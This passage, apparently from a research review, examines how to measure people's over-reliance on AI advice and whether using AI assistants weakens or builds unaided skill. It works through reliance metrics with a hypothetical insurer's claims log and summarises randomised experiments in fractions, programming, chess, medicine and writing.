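To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers often ask for an answer before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them did this. Suppose the insurer does the same, and its handlers' first answers are exactly as good as the unassisted group's. If handlers never abandon an answer that the assistant shares, the 1,000 decisions divide as follows:

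| First answer | Advice | Claims | Final answer follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 720 | 720 |
| wrong | right | 180 | 150 |
| right | wrong | 75 | 35 |
| wrong | wrong | 25 | 25 |

In the last row, handlers gave the same wrong answer as the assistant, but they had already reached it on their own. Ten studies in the review defined over-reliance in a way that would count these 25 claims. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

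That leaves 255 claims on which the handlers and the assistant disagreed. The handlers switched on 185 of them, a switching rate of 73 percent. This rate combines good and bad switches, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two narrower measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after seeing right advice, here 150 of 180, or 83 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept after seeing wrong advice, here 40 of 75, or 53 percent.

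A log without first answers has to rely on cruder signs, and each of them has an innocent explanation:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can mistake for over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | decisions that match the advice ÷ decisions with advice | an accurate assistant, or a user who reached the same answer alone |
| Switching rate | switches to the advised answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed | correction of first answers that were wrong |
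| Weight on advice | (final − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer) | sensible use of a better estimate |
| Override rate | recommendations the user rejects ÷ recommendations shown | a low rate because the advice is seldom wrong |
| Checking time | time between the advice appearing and the decision | an easy case, or a user who had already decided |
| Editing | share of the suggested text that the user changes | a suggestion that needed no changes |
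| Copy-paste | share of the submitted text that the user pasted from the assistant | text that the user checked before pasting |

Weight on advice applies to numerical answers. If a handler estimates a repair at £4,000, the assistant suggests £6,000 and the handler settles on £5,500, the weight is 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.75. That would be too high if the repair really cost £4,200, but not if it cost £5,500. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A handler who moves from £5,900 to £6,200 after seeing advice of £6,000 gets a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

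The override rate in the insurer's log is 7 percent. Of the 70 overrides, 40 avoided an error and 30 introduced one, so a manager who wanted more overrides would need to know whether the extra ones were likely to avoid errors or introduce them. Copy-pasting, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list among the behavioural signs of over-reliance, is also hard to interpret. A programmer may paste a suggestion to test it, and someone who retypes wrong advice leaves no record of pasting.

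Asking users to commit to a first answer may make them defend it more than they would in ordinary work. Chatbot users may not have a first answer to give. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), which analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT, notes that users may turn to it as their main source of information before they have formed any view.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Handlers who accept 60 of 100 wrong recommendations may be poor at recognising bad advice, or they may recognise it fairly well but be reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures. Sensitivity is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the response threshold is how much they lean towards accepting or rejecting advice in general.

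Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat following right advice as a "hit" and following wrong advice as a "false alarm". From the rates of each they calculate

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity d′ of zero means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A negative threshold c means they lean towards accepting advice.

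In the insurer's log, the hit rate is 870/900 and the false-alarm rate is 60/100, so d′ = 1.83 − 0.25 = 1.58 and c = −1.04. The unassisted handlers' decisions matched the advice they never saw on 720 of the 900 claims where the recommendation was good and 25 of the 100 where it was bad, which gives d′ = 1.52 and c = −0.08. So the advice mostly made handlers more willing to accept recommendations, good or bad, and hardly changed how well their decisions separated the two.

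Telling handlers to be more sceptical, as a manager might after seeing the 60 percent figure, could increase their total errors. If their sensitivity stayed the same and their threshold moved to zero, they would accept only about 21 of the 100 wrong recommendations but reject about 193 of the 900 right ones, raising total errors from 90 to about 215. If the assistant is right nine times in ten and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best threshold at this sensitivity is about −1.39, which is slightly more accepting than the handlers' current threshold. Learning to recognise wrong advice would help them more than becoming more sceptical.

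Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much performance is lost to each of the two problems. They define reliance only over disagreements, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Suppose the claim files always contained enough evidence to settle a disagreement. An ideal decision-maker would then get 975 of the 1,000 claims right, missing only the 25 where the first answer and the advice were both wrong. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the assistant on exactly 185 disagreements, as the handlers did, would get 970 right. The handlers got 910. They therefore lost 5 correct decisions by siding with the assistant slightly too often and 60 by siding with it on the wrong claims. Real files are less conclusive, so the avoidable loss would be smaller.

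People do not always lean towards accepting advice. Berger and colleagues analysed about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People adopted right advice that contradicted their first answer only 34 percent of the time, and they kept a right first answer 80 percent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting both.

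These figures cover only disagreements, so they are not comparable with the d′ of 1.58 and c of −1.04 above. If the insurer counts only its 255 disagreements, its d′ falls to 1.05 and its c moves to −0.44, because this excludes the claims on which handlers agreed with the assistant from the start. Analysts who report sensitivity or threshold have to state which cases they included.

### Estimating unassisted skill

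Unassisted scores are hard to compare because people rarely face equally difficult claims. Item response theory, a branch of test design, deals with this by giving each person an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct decision is 50 percent. Suppose the difficulty of a typical storm claim rises from −0.4 in December to 0.5 in June. A handler whose ability stays at 1.0 would fall from 80 percent correct to 62 percent without losing any skill.

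The model estimates abilities and difficulties together, from many people's answers to overlapping tasks. Its predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a general loss of skill looks the same as a general rise in difficulty. If every handler lost half a unit of ability by June, the model would fit equally well with abilities unchanged and every June claim half a unit harder. The insurer can separate the two explanations by including some claims whose difficulty it established before the assistant arrived, or by giving the June claims to people who never had the assistant.

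Precision is another obstacle. An unassisted decision contributes at most a quarter of a unit of information about ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Each handler would have to decide about 45 claims without assistance to bring the standard error down to 0.3. Even then, a fall of half a unit in one person's ability would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the insurer would have to look for atrophy in groups of handlers.

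Assisted decisions are far more plentiful but contain much less information about the person. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, consider test-takers who send in the AI's own output whenever they cannot do a task. If the AI succeeds at rate g and the person would succeed alone at rate F, the chance of a correct answer is

P = g + (1 − g)F

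When an assistant helps with a decision, the information each answer gives about the user's own skill is multiplied by 1 − g/P, where g is the probability that the assistant is right and P is the probability that the assisted answer is right. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time and a claims handler working alone would be right half the time, P is 0.95 and the factor is about 0.05. The insurer would need about 19 assisted decisions to learn as much about the handler as from one unassisted decision.

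Skill at working with AI is also partly distinct from skill at working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated the two separately, using answers from 667 people to 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with a language model. Where solo ability could be measured most precisely, its correlation with ability alongside AI was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Even a correlation of 0.79 would leave 38 percent of the variation in assisted ability unexplained by solo ability. Each person gave only about three solo answers, so the result describes the group and does not reliably rank individuals.

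Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 1,621 people, some of whom received one-way AI advice. The people who received advice varied nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. If a user defers readily, their assisted accuracy will therefore change with the assistant's error rate, even if their own skill does not.

### When users choose what to do alone

An ability estimate can still mislead if users choose which tasks to do without help. Suppose a claims handler used to decide every claim alone, getting 95 percent of easy claims and 70 percent of hard ones right. The claims were split evenly between the two kinds, so overall accuracy was 82.5 percent. After a year with the assistant, the handler's unaided accuracy has fallen to 90 percent on easy claims and 55 percent on hard ones, but the handler now passes every hard claim to the assistant. Unassisted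 accuracy in the log therefore rises from 82.5 to 90 percent, even though the handler has become less skilled at both kinds of claim.

Adjusting for difficulty would expose the decline in this example, but not if the handler chose which claims to do alone for reasons the log does not record. For example, a handler who knows one insurer's policies by heart may do that insurer's claims alone, but not other claims that are equally difficult for the average handler.

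Designers of educational software have the same problem. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that students skip questions for reasons connected to their ability and the question's difficulty, which distorts estimates of what they know. If the software then uses a distorted estimate to choose the next question, the error can compound. The direction of the bias is hard to guess because some learners choose familiar tasks and others work on their weaknesses, according to research summarised in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026). Estimates of how fast students learn also depend on which observations the analyst includes, according to *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026), which re-examined an earlier finding of "astonishing regularity" in those rates.

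Selective answering is sometimes harmless, and an analyst can check whether it is. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) examined classroom polls that students could answer or ignore. How much a student answered was almost unrelated to estimated ability (a correlation of 0.03), and students of different ability answered questions of similar difficulty. When the researchers estimated difficulty separately from frequent and infrequent participants, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.70. They concluded that the effect on the ability scale was largely benign, because participation mostly reflected attendance. The insurer has less reason to assume that selection is harmless, since its handlers ask for help when they want it. It would do better to switch the assistant off for a random sample of claims.

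### Labelling conversations with language models

A conversation with a chatbot has no single recommendation to accept or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Researchers therefore often classify what users do in their messages, such as asking for a solution or explaining their own reasoning. Logs can contain far more messages than people have time to read, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify them.

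Ibrahim and colleagues used three models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether they involved over-reliance. They counted an incident only if all three models labelled it as over-reliance, and one of the researchers checked the labels. This rule reduces false alarms, but it misses real cases that only two models flag and cannot correct a mistake that all three make.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, show why comparison with human labels is necessary. Three models labelled messages from people who were playing board games with an assistant's help, and the majority decided. Human coders labelled some of the same messages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

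κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each apply a label to a third of messages at random, they will agree on about 56 percent of messages on average. For coders who use the label at that same rate, a kappa of 0.62 means they agree on about 83 percent.

On a sample of 150 messages, the three-model panel's agreement with a human coder was 0.94 for requests for a solution but 0.62 for "thinking aloud", in which players put their reasoning into words. The models agreed with each other more closely on thinking aloud, at 0.81 in one game and 0.75 in the other, so agreement among models can't replace human checks.

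A label can also be reliable and still too broad. One player asked the assistant whether it was certain and had considered other outcomes, then announced a plan to take three more turns. The panel counted the plan as thinking aloud, although it concerned the conversation more than the board. The same label covered players who proposed a move and asked whether it was any good, and they were much more likely than others with that label to receive the best move in reply.

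Random labelling errors usually weaken a correlation, which makes a real relationship harder to find. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a classifier tends to mislabel fluent writing as reasoning, and fluent writers also do better on the later test, the labels will exaggerate the link between reasoning and performance. The insurer would need to check the classifier on its own handlers' messages, separately for different kinds of writer.

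### Which conversations predict unassisted performance

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues examined whether the way people talk to an assistant predicts how well they do without it. They recruited people online who could write a competent prompt and did not consider themselves skilled at the game. Each participant made a first move alone, finished that puzzle with an AI coach, and then played similar puzzles without the coach. The researchers gave the coach the best next move so that differences in its accuracy would not affect the result. The coach could explain the position or just give the move, depending on what the player asked.

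In a first study of 139 people playing Connect Four, those who did well unaided had thought aloud more often. A second study tested two behaviours, thinking aloud and asking for solutions, on 111 people playing Othello. The outcome was the number of discs a player held at the end, out of 64. Another 100 people played Othello without AI.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with later unassisted score |
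|---|---|---|
| thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for solutions did better while they had the coach and worse once it was gone. Assisted and unassisted scores were negatively correlated, at −0.31. An employer who ranked these players by their assisted scores would therefore tend to place those who did worse without the coach higher.

Access to the coach made little difference overall to how people performed on later puzzles. During the assisted puzzle, players with AI finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. On the later puzzles, the difference was 0.25 discs, with an interval from −0.58 to 1.09. Players who thought aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages held 1.78 more discs than the group without AI.

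That last figure compares only the people in the AI group who reasoned aloud the most with everyone in the other group, so it does not measure the benefit of thinking aloud. The other group presumably also included people who like to reason things through, and such people might have done better with or without a coach.

The researchers adjusted for the correctness of the first unaided move, the player's confidence in it and self-rated skill. The link with thinking aloud remained, but these measures barely predicted unassisted scores even among people without AI, so adjusting for them could not rule out differences in ability or attention. Asking for solutions may likewise be a sign that a player is already struggling. To find out whether thinking aloud helps, researchers would have to assign some players at random to do it.

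One part of the study tested cause and effect by rewriting real messages and sending them to the assistant again, with the board and the earlier conversation unchanged. Turning a message into a direct request for the next move made the assistant more likely to give that move. This shows that wording changes the help people receive, but not that it changes what they can do later.

The study also has little bearing on atrophy. The participants were inexperienced players who took the unaided test straight afterwards, so they had no established skill and no time to lose one. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between players unexplained. The insurer could reasonably use such a measure to decide which handlers to test unaided, but not to conclude that a particular handler has lost skill.

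### What self-reports add

Surveys can supply facts that a log lacks. A handler who accepts advice in ten seconds may have checked the policy on paper, phoned a colleague or not checked at all, and only the handler knows which. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) combined activity logs with self-reports from programming students. It found no discrepancies that suggested faulty memory but noted that students may have left things out.

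Surveys are much weaker evidence of skill because, as Peh and colleagues put it, self-report measures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. In the Othello study, people who had used the coach rated their success on the later unaided puzzles higher than people who had never had it did, although their scores were not reliably better. Experienced software developers working with AI have even misjudged their own speed.

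In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used AI. Less effort is ambiguous, like faster work in a log, so a survey alone cannot show whether the workers have lost any skill. But combined with a log, such answers could help an employer decide whether short checking times reflect expertise or inattention.

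*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, January 2026) compared beliefs with performance directly. The study surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who were confident they could check the solution to a difficult problem rose from 86 to 91 percent, then fell to 68 percent. Over the same period, daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent.

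The samples are too small to show that people are losing the ability to check AI's work. The fall from the first survey to the last corresponds to about 18 of 21 people against 15 of 22, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample also changed, with the share of students rising from 43 to 61 percent. There was no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

In the study's last survey, 94 percent of respondents believed that the AI's solution to a problem about maximising profit under constraints was correct, but only 48 percent of answers were. The question about belief was for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, whereas the accuracy figure seems to cover everyone who answered, so some of the wrong answers may have come from people who had not used it. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether participants could check a solution,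 and suggest giving people AI solutions that contain deliberate errors.

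## Experiments that take the assistant away

The most direct way to find out what people can do without an assistant is to take it away and test them. In the experiments below, researchers randomly chose who could use AI while practising a task, or which kind of AI help they could use, and then tested everyone without it. Random assignment means the groups should differ in ability and motivation only by luck, so a clear difference in test scores is an effect of the access they had during practice. If the comparison group worked without AI throughout, that difference is the skilling effect.

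The insurer could run such an experiment by randomly choosing which new recruits have the assistant during their first month, then asking all the recruits to decide the same claims without it. The interaction log would record how each recruit used the assistant, for instance whether they asked for a verdict or for an explanation of the policy. Because the recruits would choose how to use it, the log alone couldn't prove that one kind of use led to better decisions than another.

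### Fractions and reading comprehension

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without it, and both were then given three more problems to do alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. A session took about 15 minutes. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem without penalty.

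| Experiment | People analysed | Solved on the test (AI / no AI) | Skipped on the test (AI / no AI) | Effect on solving, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

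The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet the second requirement by copying its answers. The analysis therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone who was dropped would have failed all three test problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55 percent.

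That is the extreme case, but Liu and colleagues recognised the problem. In the second experiment, they excluded 41 people from each group based on an unaided pretest. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is more trustworthy, and it held up when they kept only people who had solved all three pretest problems.

The evidence that people give up more easily is mixed. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment but could easily be due to chance in the second fractions experiment (p = 0.24). Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping accounts for part of the gap in solve rates. In the second fractions experiment, people correctly answered about 79 percent of the problems they attempted after practising with AI and 83 percent after practising without it.

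Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Ordinary work may feel slow after a run of instant answers, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can manage. The researchers measured neither. People may also give up because losing a tool mid-task is annoying. To control for this, the researchers gave the comparison group in the second experiment a sidebar of worked examples and removed that too, but a few familiar examples are a smaller loss than an assistant that answers everything.

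### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill that was new to all their participants. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. After at most 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI.

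The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 percent. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the loss could be small or very large. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although all 26 of its members completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

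Screen recordings suggest that the comparison group learned more because its members ran into more errors. The typical member encountered three while programming, compared with one in the AI group, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding and fixing errors. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this analysis in advance, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a separate test.

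The researchers also found that many people who agree to work without AI use it anyway. In a first pilot on another recruitment platform, 35 percent of the comparison group used AI, and in a second pilot about 25 percent did despite explicit warnings. Secret use makes the two groups more alike if it happens during practice and hides missing skill if it happens during the test. For the main study, the researchers changed platforms and checked the recordings. Online experiments that only ask people not to use AI remain exposed to this problem.

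### Chess and school mathematics

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025), more than 200 chess-club students trained on a custom app for 12 weeks. According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every student when a position contained an important opportunity and revealed the best move if the student missed it. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand. Students with the button improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for those without it.

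Everyone in this experiment had some AI help, so it measures the effect of adding the button. We can't tell from it whether a 30 percent gain is better or worse than students would have achieved without any AI.

The students used the button sparingly at first. By the end they were pressing it every three to four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, even though some told interviewers that it would not help them win games against people. Strong players overused it too. The gap was still there in tests weeks after the training ended. However, students with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from playing less. It might be smaller in a course that required a fixed number of games.

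Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two chatbots in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17 percent lower on an unaided exam than students who practised without AI. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions, essentially eliminated the harm but did not improve on practice without AI.

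*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the loss with the ordinary chatbot to 0.19 standard deviations, about the same as the loss in the second fractions experiment. While practising with the chatbot, the students had solved more problems than the comparison group, so a school that looked only at practice records would have concluded that the chatbot was helping them learn.

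According to Contractor and Reyes, the trial included 839 Turkish students. The researchers assigned them to the chatbots in groups, and students in the same group tend to have similar results, so the trial provides less information than it would if they had assigned each student individually.

### Logic puzzles at two prices

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost for using AI help. They analysed data from 124 people who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. Everyone worked unaided at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then unaided again. One group had no AI. The other two could use AI to reveal the correct position of one object at a time, which took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point.

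The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This pattern is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference of 0.63 between no AI and cheap help reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The 95 percent interval for the effect of cheap help, compared with no AI, runs from about 1.6 fewer objects per minute to about 0.3 more. Roughly 40 percent of the people who could buy help never did, which made any effect harder to detect.

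The three groups were equally accurate in the final round, but the cheap-help group took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference.

### Experiments in which AI help improved later skill

Other experiments with the same design had the opposite result. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and tutor?*, 2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge from chest scans whether a lump in the lung was cancerous. In their first study, trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. For one group, an AI system marked the lump, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. When trainees later judged 30 new scans unaided, those who had seen the AI's annotations got 71.0 percent right, compared with 67.8 percent for those who had not, a difference of 3.2 points (interval 0.2 to 6.3).

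The second study came closer to taking away a working tool. One group had the AI's help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. On the last 15, they got 87.7 percent right, against 77.8 percent for trainees who had worked alone throughout, a difference of 9.9 points (interval 6.0 to 13.8). While they had the AI, they disagreed with 76 percent of its wrong classifications and 14 percent of its right ones, so they were not simply copying it.

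In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in writing. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on clear professional writing. Some then practised improving a poor cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it instantly, some practised without the tool, and some did not practise. On an unaided test, people who had practised with the tool wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone. A day later the difference was 0.41.

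Yet they had made only about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice. An analyst who used keystrokes to measure learning would have ranked the groups in the wrong order. In a later experiment, people who read an AI-written letter and typed nothing did as well on the test as those who had practised with the tool.

The size of the benefit depends on who judges the letters. GPT-4o gave the main scores, rating the letters on the same writing principles that the tool applied. Human readers also favoured AI practice, but by a modest margin. When they chose which of two letters deserved an interview, they picked letters from the AI-practice group 54 percent of the time and letters from the group that practised alone 50 percent of the time.

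Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test straight afterwards (p = 0.034). About 76 percent of that advantage remained a week later. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

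Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average covers very different products, including tutors designed to teach, but it does show that the losses in mathematics and programming are not the usual result of giving learners AI. There are also null results. In one trial from their survey, with 275 participants, two chatbots raised scores on the exercise itself but neither improved unaided knowledge.

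### What separates the gains from the losses

People learned from the cancer system and the writing tool even though both supplied finished answers. This counts against a common explanation, that harm comes from finished answers rather than hints. The mathematics trial does fit that explanation, since the chatbot that gave solutions lowered exam scores and the one that gave hints did not.

He and colleagues argue that learning depends on whether learners still see, and have to think about, the evidence behind the answer. A trainee with an AI estimate still has the scan on the screen and has to make a diagnosis, whereas someone who copies "13/20" into a box need not look at the fractions. Lira and colleagues similarly argue that a well-written letter is a useful example because it shows what makes it good, while the final answer to a mathematics problem does not show the method.

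It also matters what people would have learned without the AI. In several of the experiments that found losses, the comparison group had good sources of instruction anyway:

| Experiment | Result on the unaided test | What the comparison group could learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | worse with AI | the correct solution after each mistake |
| Shen and Tamkin | worse with AI | instructions, web search and their own errors |
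| *AI-Enabled Chess Training* | smaller gain with the button | the same alerts, and the best move after a miss at a flagged position |
| Wu and colleagues | perhaps a smaller gain with AI | the correct solution after each puzzle |
| Contractor and Reyes | better with AI | an introductory text and the web |
| He and colleagues | better with AI | an instructor's ten cases, then scans without annotations |
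| Lira and colleagues | better with AI | a lesson and one suggested improvement |

At the positions that the chess app flagged, the button mainly saved students the effort of searching, since it showed them little they would not have learned a moment later. At other positions it did reveal moves they would not otherwise have seen, but students with the button still improved less. In the writing experiment, people who practised alone scored no better a day later than those who had not practised (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations), so learners lose almost nothing when an AI tool displaces practice of that kind.

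The fit is imperfect because the undergraduates without AI had the whole web to learn from and still did worse. Motivation may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee, as did Shen and Tamkin, who also told the developers to work as fast as they could. In the three experiments with clear gains, participants could earn money for good performance, and the writers knew in advance that they would be tested without AI. In a workplace, where speed usually counts for more than learning, the gains could be smaller.

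These experiments differ in task, tool and pay, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. To find out, a researcher would have to vary one factor at a time. For example, the insurer could give every recruit the same assistant but announce an unaided test to only half of them.

### The effect of access and the effect of asking for answers

Many of these researchers also compared people within the group with AI and found large differences in learning between ways of using it. The experiments don't establish that these ways of using AI caused the differences, because random assignment determined only who had access, and users chose for themselves what to ask.

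A small adjustment converts the effect of access into an effect of use. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 67 percentage points. If permission made no difference to anyone who ignored it, the whole effect must come from students who used AI because they were allowed to:

effect on those users = effect of access ÷ increase in the share who used AI = 0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 0.40 standard deviations

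This is an average over everything those students did with the AI, so it doesn't show whether asking for explanations was better than asking for a draft.

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants with access to the assistant how they had used it. When participants said they hadn't used it, the researchers checked their answers against the chat logs.

| Group | People | Solved on the test | Change from pretest, in percentage points |
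|---|---|---|---|
| had AI, asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 |
| had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 |
| had AI, did not use it | 37 | 89% | +11 |
| no access | 277 | 77% | +1 |

The differences in the table may partly reflect who chose to ask for answers, ask for hints or decline help, so they don't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is safe. Neither group in the last two rows used AI, but the people who had turned it down scored 12 points higher than those who never had it, with an interval of roughly 3 to 21 points. Having a sidebar they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions. More probably, the people who declined help were more able or more determined from the start. The pretest did not detect this, but its three short problems measure skill only roughly.

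If the strongest people declined help, those who accepted it were weaker than average. By chance, the comparison group should have included a similar 12 percent of strong people, and without them it would have scored about 75 percent. The people who used the assistant averaged 68 percent, so using it seems to have lowered their scores by about 7 points. We cannot tell how that loss divides between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, because we don't know what each group would have scored without help.

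Another reason for caution is that delegation may be a sign of low skill as well as a cause of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that novices more often copied, pasted and delegated, while experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically.

The same caution applies to the six patterns that Shen and Tamkin identified by watching the screen recordings:

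| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
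| asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The highest average is based on two people. Shen and Tamkin also defined the categories after the experiment, from the same recordings, so another sample might divide differently.

The recordings show that simple counts can mislead. Developers who questioned the assistant about its code looked almost the same as full delegators until they asked their follow-up questions. Pasting the assistant's code was faster than retyping it, but both groups scored about the same on the quiz, so an employer who counted pastes would learn something about speed but almost nothing about understanding.

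Wu and colleagues measured the share of time that a person spent on a puzzle before first asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, even after the researchers controlled for initial ability, whereas the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. The lower end of the interval for the time share was barely above zero. Cause could also run the other way, because someone who is improving quickly needs help later or not at all, so the researchers describe the relationship as an association.

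In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students chose how to use AI. Those who used it mainly to explain concepts kept their test gains a week later, while those who had it write for them lost their gains in essay quality once they no longer had access to it.

To measure the effect of a way of using AI, researchers have to assign it, or assign something that changes it. The chess button and the hint-giving chatbot come close, because they change what a learner can get by asking. Researchers can also vary the price of help. In the puzzle experiment, people made 6.67 requests each when help was cheap and 3.33 when it was expensive, and the cheap-help group improved by 0.34 fewer correct objects per minute. Dividing the second difference by the first suggests that each extra request reduced improvement by about 0.1. Both differences are too uncertain for that figure to be useful, but a larger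 experiment of the same kind could estimate it properly. The insurer could do something similar by requiring a randomly chosen half of its handlers to enter a provisional verdict before the assistant displays its own.

### How much of this is skill atrophy

In most of these experiments, participants had no established skill to lose. None of the developers had used Trio before. The chess students and puzzle solvers improved under every condition, though some improved less. Where AI did harm, people learned more slowly, which is a mild form of failed skill acquisition.

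The fractions experiments come closest to showing atrophy, because most adults have already learned fractions and the participants who asked for answers did worse on the test than on the pretest. But forgetting is far too slow to explain the result. At the rate in the meta-analysis of procedural skills discussed earlier, a loss of 0.20 standard deviations would take two and a half months, and these participants had gone about ten minutes without practice. The test problems were also harder than the pretest problems.

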